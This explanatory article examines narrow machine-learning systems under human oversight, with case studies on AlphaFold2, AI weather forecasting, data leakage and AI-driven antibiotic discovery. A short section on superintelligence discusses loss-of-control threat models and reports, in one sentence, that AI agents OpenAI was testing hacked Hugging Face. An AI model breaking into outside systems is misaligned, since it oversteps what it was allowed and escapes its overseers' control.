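# Narrow machine learning beyond human capacity, under human oversight: benefits and risks

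## What narrow systems, human oversight and net benefit mean

Narrow machine learning means training a model for one task or a few related tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, marking possible tumours on an X-ray or flagging suspicious bank transfers. Some of these models do analysis that no unaided person could, and people decide what to do with the results.

Supporters of this arrangement hope to get many of the benefits expected from powerful AI without the dangers they attribute to autonomous superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre urges governments to block AI that combines high autonomy, broad scope and superhuman ability, and urges developers to build controllable tools instead. His "Tool AI", which leaves decisions to people, includes general-purpose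 assistants as well as narrow models. The hope is probably most plausible for the narrow models, which have a track record to examine.

### Training, testing and use

A machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand, whereas a conventional program is a list of instructions. In image recognition, for example, the model takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. A scoring rule compares this output with the correct label, and the training procedure works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, makes them, and moves on to the next picture. Aguirre notes that essentially all modern neural networks are produced by running this same loop a huge number of times.

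The score can come from the results of a program's actions instead of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the program acts in an environment (such as a game of Go), receives a numerical reward for the result, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward.

A model with enough weights can reproduce the examples it was trained on, so a good score on them is little evidence of how it will perform on new cases. Developers therefore hold some cases back and test the model on those. The CASP competition in protein research does this strictly. Since 1994 its organisers have given entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had only just determined, and have kept the structures secret until the predictions were in (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence*, the background paper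 to the 2024 chemistry Nobel). A prospective test is stricter still, because the prediction is recorded before anyone knows the answer.

After testing, people use the model on new cases, which may differ from the earlier ones. This difference is called distribution shift. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, gives the example of a Tesla on autopilot that in 2016 failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The crash was fatal, and the training data had contained too few such scenes. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had similar trouble with rare cancers and atypical patients.

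A held-out test won't reveal this if its cases come from the same source as the training data. A system may not detect that a case is unlike those it was trained on, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way to hand the case to a person. Some systems do report their uncertainty, such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which estimates how likely the parts of each prediction are to be correct.

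### What puts a problem beyond human capacity

A task can be beyond human capacity because there is too much data to read, because people would finish too late, or because the answer depends on patterns that nobody can state as rules. All three reasons apply to predicting how proteins fold.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, which folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape gives the protein its function. In 1961 the chemist Christian Anfinsen concluded that the sequence of the chain alone determines the shape, so that anyone who knows the sequence should in principle be able to predict the fold. Eight years later Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how many folds there are to choose from. The count for a chain of 100 units depends on how many positions one allows each unit, as an entry on the reference site Encyclopedia.pub sets out:

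| Positions per unit | Possible shapes of a 100-unit chain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰ |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts the number of possible shapes at "at least" 10⁴⁷, and says a chain folding at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Estimates based on more generous assumptions exceed 10¹⁰⁰.

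These numbers measure the length of a blind search, but a real protein folds in milliseconds and does not search blindly. Zwanzig and colleagues showed in 1992 that a small energy penalty on unfavourable positions, a few times the typical thermal energy of a molecule, is enough to bring the folding time down to a biologically plausible one. So although the space is too large for anyone to try every shape, its size gives little indication of how clever a predictor has to be.

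Imaging a single protein with X-ray crystallography often took years, and researchers had done it for around 200,000 of the roughly 200 million proteins they have discovered. No chemist could read through the databases of sequences and structures to find regularities, and half a century after Anfinsen, nobody had written down rules that reliably predicted a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold2, trained on those databases, produces a structure in minutes.

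Of these obstacles, only the missing rules call for machine learning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that computers have long beaten people at arithmetic, and also classes AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. A patient person can follow a calculator's working, but nobody can check a predicted structure that way, because the steps from sequence to shape are millions of weighted sums with no stated reason behind them. Biologists can instead judge the model against structures they measure with X-rays. "Beyond human capacity" here therefore means beyond what people can do unaided.

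### Narrow or general, advisory or acting

A narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, while a general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, including ones it was not specifically trained for. Aguirre points out that a top chess program's scope is predictable, because it will not generally do anything except play chess, even though it makes moves that no human could foresee.

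*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid, with skill on one axis and breadth on the other. Skill is graded against skilled adults and runs from "emerging" up to "superhuman", which means better than all of them. Breadth is either "narrow" or "general". The grid lists AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and defines superintelligence as a system that is superhuman and general.

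*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think two categories are too few and prefer five degrees of generality. The objection is reasonable, because "a small family of tasks" has no sharp boundary and a developer can widen a model one task at a time. The two-way split is still good enough for the clear cases.

Whether a system advises or acts is a different distinction. In their own paper, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes them, and a medical program that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. Breadth need not change at all between the members of each pair. The grid of Morris and colleagues likewise leaves this matter out: as *Definitional alignment before capability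 alignment* (2026) observes, their scheme grades autonomy as a further dimension, separate from both performance and generality. Every combination exists:

| | Advises, and a person acts | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A model that marks possible tumours for a doctor | A controller that regulates a building's temperature; a bank's system that blocks suspicious transfers |
| **General** | A chatbot that answers a question | A language-model agent that operates a computer |

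A system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal is an agent. Its affordances are the actions open to it, and these depend on what people connect it to. The same underlying model can therefore sit in the left-hand column on Monday and in the right-hand one on Tuesday, with no retraining in between. Narrowness offers no guarantee against goals either. A Go program is about as narrow as software gets, and its developers trained it to win. (Whether any AI counts as an agent in the full human sense is a dispute of its own; Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, holds that none does.)

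A system that only gives advice can still affect the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 for their power to change the world. A system that works only through human intermediaries but substantially influences what they do scores 3, the same as one that moves physical objects within tight limits. They offer the scores as rough heuristics, but the equal rating seems right, because a person who passes along every recommendation adds very little protection.

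### From data to action

A model affects the world through a chain of steps, from data to model to output to a person who acts on it. With proteins, for example, AlphaFold2 might draw on databases to predict a structure, which a biologist then uses to pick an enzyme for an experiment. Any step can go wrong, and people can oversee more than one step.

datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes the usual forms.

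- **Approving each case** ("human in the loop"). The check sits between output and action. Software drafts a decision on a benefits claim, and an employee corrects or signs it before anything happens.
- **Monitoring with power to intervene** ("human on the loop"). The system acts, as a fraud detector does when it blocks a payment, and an analyst watches the stream and can reverse the action.
- **Institutional checks** ("human in command"). These cover the whole chain. Managers decide what the system is for and what level of error they will accept, audit its results, and can suspend it.

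The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, considered having a person approve each decision "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. The obvious reason is volume. A model that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 errors in a million transactions, and a reviewer who checked every transaction would see 99 correct outputs for every wrong one. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

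An approval step can thus have little effect on decisions. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, often followed the program. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it acted alone when people rely this heavily on its recommendations. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name.

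The condition about information is the hardest to meet when a model exceeds human capacity. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an industrial control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. A reviewer who cannot redo the analysis has to rely on other evidence, such as an independent measurement or the model's record on earlier cases. Such evidence helps much more in some fields than in others. A biologist can check a prediction by measuring the protein, but an officer who detains a suspect never learns what the suspect would have done if free.

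### Superintelligence, loss of control and the two questions

The current definition of superintelligence is AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in the 1960s. Superintelligence remains hypothetical (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, 2026).

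The central fear about superintelligence is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots would make this more likely than not within a few decades. Responding to the nearer-term worry, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Both are expert opinions, since no superintelligent system exists to measure. But control problems can arise without superintelligence. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

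In Aguirre's view, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A narrow, supervised model may have superhuman intelligence within its field, but it lacks generality and its users don't give it autonomy, so there is reason to expect it to avoid this danger.

The first question, about net benefit, is whether such systems do more good than harm compared with what people would have done without them. Each harm has to be weighted by how much it matters. A missed cancer, for example, should count for more than an unnecessary second scan, and medicine has a specific formula for weighing such errors. The second question, about control, is whether keeping a system narrow and supervised avoids the dangers that people attribute to autonomous superintelligence.

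Whether people can control a system and whether it does more good than harm are separate questions. Hospitals could stop using Watson for Oncology at any time, but that did not make its treatment recommendations sound. A controllable model can also be useless if its predictions are accurate but don't change anyone's decisions. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help a drug company discard them, but it could also help a poisoner choose among them. This kind of misuse depends on the system doing what its user wants, so a system can pass every test of controllability and still be dangerous when its user intends harm.

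## Tests against known answers: protein structure and weather

Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure about a narrow system, provided that someone can find out the right answer. Protein research and weather forecasting have unusually good tests because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows.

### How AlphaFold2 predicts a structure

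Earlier programs faced an enormous number of possible shapes. They also had no formula for rating a shape's plausibility that was accurate enough to pick the right one out of the many that looked almost as good, as Mohnen and Gans (2026) explain in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. Modellers did best when they could use the measured structure of a close evolutionary relative of the protein as a template. Without one, their accuracy fell sharply.

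AlphaFold2 starts from the protein's amino acid sequence. It searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that each column holds the same position in many related proteins. If two columns vary together, that is a clue that the positions are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a bulkier amino acid at position 12 may spoil the fit unless position 80 changes too, so the two tend to change together over evolutionary time.

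The network also keeps a table, which its developers call the pair representation, with a cell for every pair of positions. For a chain of 300 amino acids, the table has 90,000 cells, and each cell holds a list of numbers encoding what the network has computed so far about how the two positions relate. The network updates the table and the aligned sequences dozens of times, using each to revise the other. Some updates use geometry. If A is near B and B is near C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network revises each pair's cell using the cells that link the two positions to each of the others.

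It then turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that it can shift and rotate, starts with all the pieces in the same place, and moves them over several rounds until they form a folded chain. It then repeats the whole calculation a few times, each time using the previous answer as an extra input.

Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers trained the network to predict, with this score, how closely the distances around that amino acid would match those in a measured structure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence. Scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape, and biologists shouldn't interpret the coordinates there.

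Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on measured structures, sequence data, and its own high-confidence predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Measured structures were scarce because one can cost $100,000 to $300,000. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 530,000 proteins that Mohnen and Gans studied had a measured structure before AlphaFold2.

### The CASP score and what it leaves out

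CASP, the blind contest in protein prediction, uses a score called GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as well as they can and check how far each amino acid is from where it should be. They then average four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the measured position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. If 60% of a protein's amino acids fall within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 330 / 4 = 82.5.

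In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. Researchers had informally treated a score of 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, since two measurements of the same protein also differ slightly. Because the contest is blind, this result is among the clearest demonstrations of superhuman accuracy in any field.

However, the score is coarse for both small and large errors. An amino acid that is 0.2 ångströms out of place earns the same credit as one that is 0.9 out, yet Mohnen and Gans note that drug designers and people interpreting disease mutations sometimes need near-atomic precision. An error of 9 ångströms lowers the score no more than an error of 50.

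GDT_TS also compares one predicted shape with one measured shape, but many proteins work by moving. A channel in a cell membrane opens and shuts, for example, so a perfect prediction of the closed form may leave out what the biologist wanted to know. Proteins also bind to other proteins, DNA and drugs, often changing shape as they do. According to Mohnen and Gans, neither motion nor binding reduces to a clean computational problem as folding does. Biologists have mostly studied both by experiment, and have done more such experiments since AlphaFold2 came out.

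CASP can only test predictions on proteins whose structures a laboratory has managed to measure, and laboratories tend to pick proteins that dissolve well and form a single compact unit. A high average score on these is weaker evidence of accuracy on difficult proteins with few known relatives. For those, the user's main protection against error is the confidence score, which is useful because it varies so much from one protein to another.

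### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, then solves the equations of motion and heat forward in time. The best-known model of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It uses a global grid with points about 9 km apart.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. The program then feeds the prediction back in as the newest state, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) lists six quantities at each of 37 heights, plus five at the surface, as the contents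 of a state. With about a million grid points, each step produces about 236 million numbers.

Any error in one round becomes part of the input to the next, so errors build up. Developers have tried different remedies. Huawei's Pangu-Weather combines networks that step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can reach day ten in ten steps. Another model, FuXi, uses three networks in turn, each tuned for a different five-day stretch.

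The training examples come mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model to fill the gaps. Most learned models also start from a physics-based analysis of current observations, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Comparisons between AI and physics-based models therefore test only one stage of forecasting, the step from today's weather to next week's.

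Learned weather models produce forecasts very quickly. GraphCast takes about a minute to forecast ten days of global weather, and in tests it beat ECMWF's flagship forecast on 90% of the measures, according to ERR Novaator's *Ülikiiret ilmaennustust pakkuv tehisaru lubab leebemat ilma*, an Estonian report.

### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in today's measurements can completely change the forecast for next week. Forecasting centres therefore produce an ensemble, typically around 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of the 50 predict frost, the chance of frost is about 30%.

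To score an ensemble, statisticians commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The second offsets part of the penalty for spread. Without it, forecasters would score best by pretending to be certain.

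Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 20 °C and 24 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 24 °C. Half of the draws from the forecast are wrong by 4 degrees and half are exactly right, so the first term is 2. Two independent draws differ by 4 degrees half of the time and agree the other half, so their average difference is also 2. The second term is half of that, or 1, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of only 22 °C would have scored 2, because a single value has no spread and its score is the error. Lower scores are better, and on average forecasters get their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

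### The European Centre's AIFS in daily use

ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version on 1 July. Its forecasts are now issued before the weather they predict, so each one is a prospective test of the model.

*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, presents the centre's own results. For most variables, both at the surface and higher up, AIFS's medium-range errors (up to about two weeks ahead) are typically 5–15% lower than the physics model's. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, so they are now as good as forecasts made half a day to a day later used to be. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it underestimates their strength.

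Averages like these hide a lot of local variation. Gascón's *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, an ECMWF presentation, reports that AIFS does well on cold days over flat land and on mountain tops but can miss the cold air that collects in valleys on still nights. At one valley station, its forecasts of winter night temperatures three days ahead were 5.3 °C too warm, against 0.6 °C for the physics model. It also gave many more false alarms during hot spells in mountainous areas. The valley errors are plausibly due in part to AIFS's coarse 31 km grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls the 9 km physics model "indispensable" for fine detail.

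ECMWF's advisory committee had noted that AIFS was ahead of the physics model on wind at 10 metres above the ground, especially over Europe, but outside researchers reached a different conclusion. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (June 2026) compared the two ensembles with readings from 9,246 weather stations between mid-September and the end of November 2025. The raw AIFS forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics model's and were behind at every range from one to fifteen days.

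Kocsis and Baran then corrected both sets of forecasts. For each station, they used the previous 60 days to estimate how far the forecasts tended to be off and how much their spread needed adjusting. This removed most of the gap between them. With the simpler of the two correction methods, the physics model kept a statistically significant lead only for the first four days and on day fifteen, and AIFS was very slightly ahead in the middle of the range. Weather services normally correct raw forecasts before issuing them, so the corrected forecasts are closer to what the public receives.

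The correction mattered more than the choice of model. Before it, both ensembles scored worse than a naive forecast that treated each station's last 50 readings as the range of possibilities. The study covers less than one season, and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the 4% figure may be out of date. Still, the result suggests that a headline figure like "5–15% better" may not hold for a particular variable at a particular place.

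### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather seems to be a case of distribution shift, so one might expect learned models to fail on it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. It takes the local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979–2017 and examines forecasts for later occasions when the weather broke them, including more than 162,000 heat records in 2020.

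All three learned models did worse than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. They predicted records too rarely and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. In AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at the values in the models' training data, a limit that the equations of physics don't have.

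The same pattern would appear without one. Suppose that on Monday, given everything known, five temperatures are equally likely for Thursday: 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 40 °C. If the local record is 41 °C and an evaluator keeps only the days that broke it, the temperatures on those days average 43 °C and the forecast looks 3 degrees too cold. If the evaluator keeps only days above 43 °C, the same forecast looks 4 degrees too cold. It looks too cold because the evaluator has excluded the days on which it was too warm.

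Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the general version. Let Z be the temperature, μ the ideal mean forecast given what is known at the time, and u a threshold. Across all outcomes the error μ − Z averages zero. Across outcomes above the threshold, its average is

b(u) = μ − E[Z | Z > u]

This is negative whenever the temperature could have landed on either side of u, and raising u makes it more negative or leaves it unchanged. (The result applies to forecasts made from the same information. Real data mix many situations, so the measured errors need not grow so neatly.)

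Developers usually train single-forecast weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, which pulls their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible future without averaging away the extremes. It predicts some records that never happen, but a test restricted to actual records doesn't count these false alarms. Forecasters can improve their score on such a test by predicting disasters more often than they expect them, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

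Zhang is also a co-author of Biegert, Zhang and colleagues' *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which counts the false alarms as well. It covers forecasts for 2022, one to ten days ahead, and includes Microsoft's Aurora. Converted to a base of 100 actual heat records, the results are:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
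| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly predicts far more records than the other models, but it also predicts about one false record for every record that happens. It ranks first on a score that counts only actual records. At longer ranges, it ranks last on a score that also counts false alarms and penalises them three times as heavily as equally large misses. The paper then separates how much information each forecast contains from how well its numbers are scaled. The four models are roughly level on information alone, with Pangu-Weather a little behind.

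Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids much of this trouble, since an ensemble can give a record a 20% chance without predicting that it will happen. Two studies from October 2026 did so for the weather of 2022. Wessel and colleagues tested how well two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, forecast heat, using the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the physics ensemble by 24% and 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones. In London on 19 July 2022, during the heatwave that brought Britain its first 40 °C, every member of the physics ensemble was still too cool twelve hours beforehand, while the learned ensembles had continued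 to give a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. They averaged the score over all days so that false alarms counted too. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles were 18–34% better on heat and 34–41% better on cold. By day ten, these leads had shrunk to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold. On wind, three of the four were better two days ahead, but a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast was 29% worse.

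About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting record heat two days ahead came from days when no record was broken. The physics ensemble had assigned too much probability to records on those days, and WeatherNext 2 assigned less. On days when records were broken, WeatherNext 2 was hardly any better. Avoiding false alarms is a real improvement, but someone who reads that a model is "better at record heat" probably expects it to be better at predicting the records that do occur.

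The right answers are also somewhat uncertain, because a "record" in these studies is usually a value in a gridded reconstruction, and the reconstructions disagree. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The two Google ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, on which Google had partly trained them, but had mixed results against ERA5. The researchers therefore also scored the forecasts against thermometer readings at 5,778 stations. On that test, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better, which are smaller leads than against the operational analysis.

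On record heat, the October papers have the stronger case, because they compare like with like and one of them checked its result against stations. Physics still has the stronger case on wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever reconstruction they used. Nobody has ruled out limits on extrapolation, either. Wessel and colleagues say their results show only that any such limits did not make the learned ensembles worse than the physics one at forecasting record heat in 2022. Roland Potthast of the German weather service, quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events*, thinks the best way forward is to combine the two kinds of model.

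### Data leakage

Every score so far is valid only if the test cases were new to the model. Researchers use the term data leakage for information about the answers getting into the training data or the inputs, which makes the score too high. For example, a hospital dataset may contain several scans from each patient. If a developer splits the scans at random into training and test sets, the same patients will appear in both, and the model can do well partly by recognising individuals.

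In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting nearly 300 papers. They also reworked several studies of civil war in which complex machine-learning models had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. By 2024 their running list had grown to 30 fields and about 650 papers. The list shows that peer review often fails to catch leakage. But it includes only known cases, so it can't show how common leakage is, and a field may have many entries simply because people have looked there.

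CASP's secrecy protects strongly against leakage. Weather researchers can't keep past weather secret, so they keep whole years out of the training data instead. Holding back random days wouldn't work, because one day's weather largely predicts the next day's. Some leakage is still possible when whole years are held back. ERA5 is a reconstruction made after the fact, and Biegert, Zhang and colleagues warn that it may include observations that no forecaster had at the time. A learned model that starts from ERA5 can therefore have a small advantage over a physics model working in real time. Aurora's training data also included 2018–2020, and so contained some of the weather that broke the 1979–2017 records, although the researchers who reported this doubt that it changed their conclusions.

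Testing a model against the dataset it was trained on creates a related problem. A model trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's systematic errors along with the weather, and its score against ERA5 improves when it reproduces either. Testing on a year held out of training doesn't help, because the errors are the same every year. Independent measurements avoid this problem, so the station comparisons are stronger evidence than their smaller margins might suggest.

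### Usefulness and the unprecedented

Accuracy scores leave out the costs on which decisions depend. The table of heat records gives an example. Per 100 records, GraphCast misses about 23 more than HRES and raises about 69 fewer false alarms. If a missed record does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm, HRES is the better basis for a warning, and if it does less, GraphCast is. A city preparing for deadly heat would probably put the ratio far above three. A power company that buys expensive reserves at every warning might not. (A forecaster could also issue a warning whenever GraphCast came close to a record, which would catch more of them at the price of more false alarms.)

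Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, which show an improvement over the physics ensemble but don't establish value for any particular decision. It also applies to proteins, since a structure can be accurate to within an ångström without helping a chemist work out which molecule would make a safe drug. Diagnostic models with excellent test scores have likewise disappointed in hospitals.

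Unprecedented cases are even harder to test, because there are no known answers to compare the forecasts with. Record-breaking events are only a partial substitute. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe has Madrid's temperatures in its training data. An unfamiliar arrangement of the atmosphere, meanwhile, may not break any record. Researchers can get a little closer to testing unprecedented cases by deleting extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them, as Wessel and colleagues recommend.

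The most extreme events have the least data. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far each new record went beyond the old one, in units of the normal year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. Across all the land they examined in 2022, heat exceeded the old record by more than two units in only 28 cases. Each case was one grid point at one time of day, and neighbouring cases may have belonged to the same heatwave.

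## Checks on new answers: laboratory experiments and mathematical proof

When a model proposes a new antibiotic, crystal or algorithm, people have no known answer to compare it with, so they have to check the proposal itself. Checking a proposal can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. The person checking doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found the answer.

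How useful such a model is depends largely on how easy its proposals are to check. A computer can check millions of short calculations quickly, so it hardly matters if nearly all of them are wrong. To check a newly designed molecule, a chemist has to make it first, which may be expensive or impossible.

### Hit rates and base rates

In a hypothetical library of 100 million molecules, 1,000 are active against some bacterium. A model finds 80% of the active molecules and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the inactive ones, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

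| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 800 | 200 |
| **Inactive** | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Molecules the model flags are roughly 800 times as likely to be active as molecules picked at random (about 0.8% versus 0.001%), but over 99% of them are still inactive.

In general, let p be the base rate, s the share of active molecules that the model finds, and f the false-positive rate. Then

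share of hits that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When active molecules are this rare, almost everything on the list is a false positive, and the improvement over chance is close to s/f, here 0.8/0.001 = 800. Finding all 1,000 active molecules would raise the share of real hits only to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 7%.

Whether 0.8% is good enough depends on the price of a test. A chemist would have to test about 126 flagged molecules to find one active one, compared with 100,000 chosen at random. At $10 a test, finding each active molecule would cost $1,260. If a supplier has to make each flagged molecule to order for $5,000, that rises to $630,000, and testing the whole list would cost about half a billion dollars. In practice, researchers start at the top of the model's ranking, where real hits should be more common, and accept that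 they will miss some further down.

### Antibiotics

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, began by testing about 2,500 drugs and natural products on the bacterium *E. coli*, and found that about 5% stopped most of its growth. They used the results to train a neural network that treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The network passes numbers along the bonds for several rounds, and with each round its description of each part of the molecule takes in more of the surroundings. This narrow system then combines the descriptions to produce its only output, an estimate of the probability that the molecule will stop *E. coli* from growing.

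The team used the model to rank 6,111 molecules that other researchers had investigated as treatments for various diseases. Of the 99 new molecules with the highest scores, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing in the dish, compared with 2 of the 63 with the lowest scores. One of the 51 was a former diabetes candidate that the team renamed halicin. It ranked 89th, so the team would have missed it by testing only the top 80. In mice whose wounds carried a bacterium resistant to the usual drugs, halicin reduced the infection below the detectable level in five of six animals within about a day. It also cleared a gut infection in all four mice that received it.

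The model then scored 107 million molecules from an online catalogue in four days, about a hundred times more than a laboratory could have screened. The team tested 23 that had high scores and looked unlike known antibiotics, and eight were active against at least one of five species of bacteria. Nobody tested the rest, so the number of antibiotics the model missed is unknown.

The team also tested molecules from another library of 9,997, which were very different from the training examples. None of the 200 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring molecules worked. However, the highest score in that library was about 0.37, compared with 0.97 among the drug candidates, so a chemist reading the scores would have expected few molecules in this library to work.

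In 2023 an improved model found a new class of antibiotics in a chemical library, according to Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*. But a screening model can only choose among molecules already listed. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) describes models that design new ones. One method repeatedly adds, swaps or deletes pieces of a molecule and keeps the versions that score highest for antibacterial activity. Another learns to compress molecules into lists of numbers and turn the lists back into molecules, so a new list produces a new molecule. Together these methods generated over 36 million designs.

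The bottleneck was making the molecules that the models designed. For gonorrhoea, the team generated more than 7 million molecules around one promising fragment and narrowed them down to 80. Chemists tried to make 27 of these and succeeded with two. One, NG1, was active, and in mice it reduced the bacteria about a thousandfold compared with a dummy treatment. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, the models also generated 29 million designs without a starting fragment. The team obtained and tested 22, of which six were active, and the best reduced a drug-resistant skin infection in mice.

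The paper's headline result, seven active compounds out of 24, evidently combines these two efforts. It leaves out the 25 molecules that chemists failed to make and 16 that they made from a simplified fragment. Only one of the 16 was active, and only weakly. Counting those 16 lowers the hit rate from 29% to 20%.

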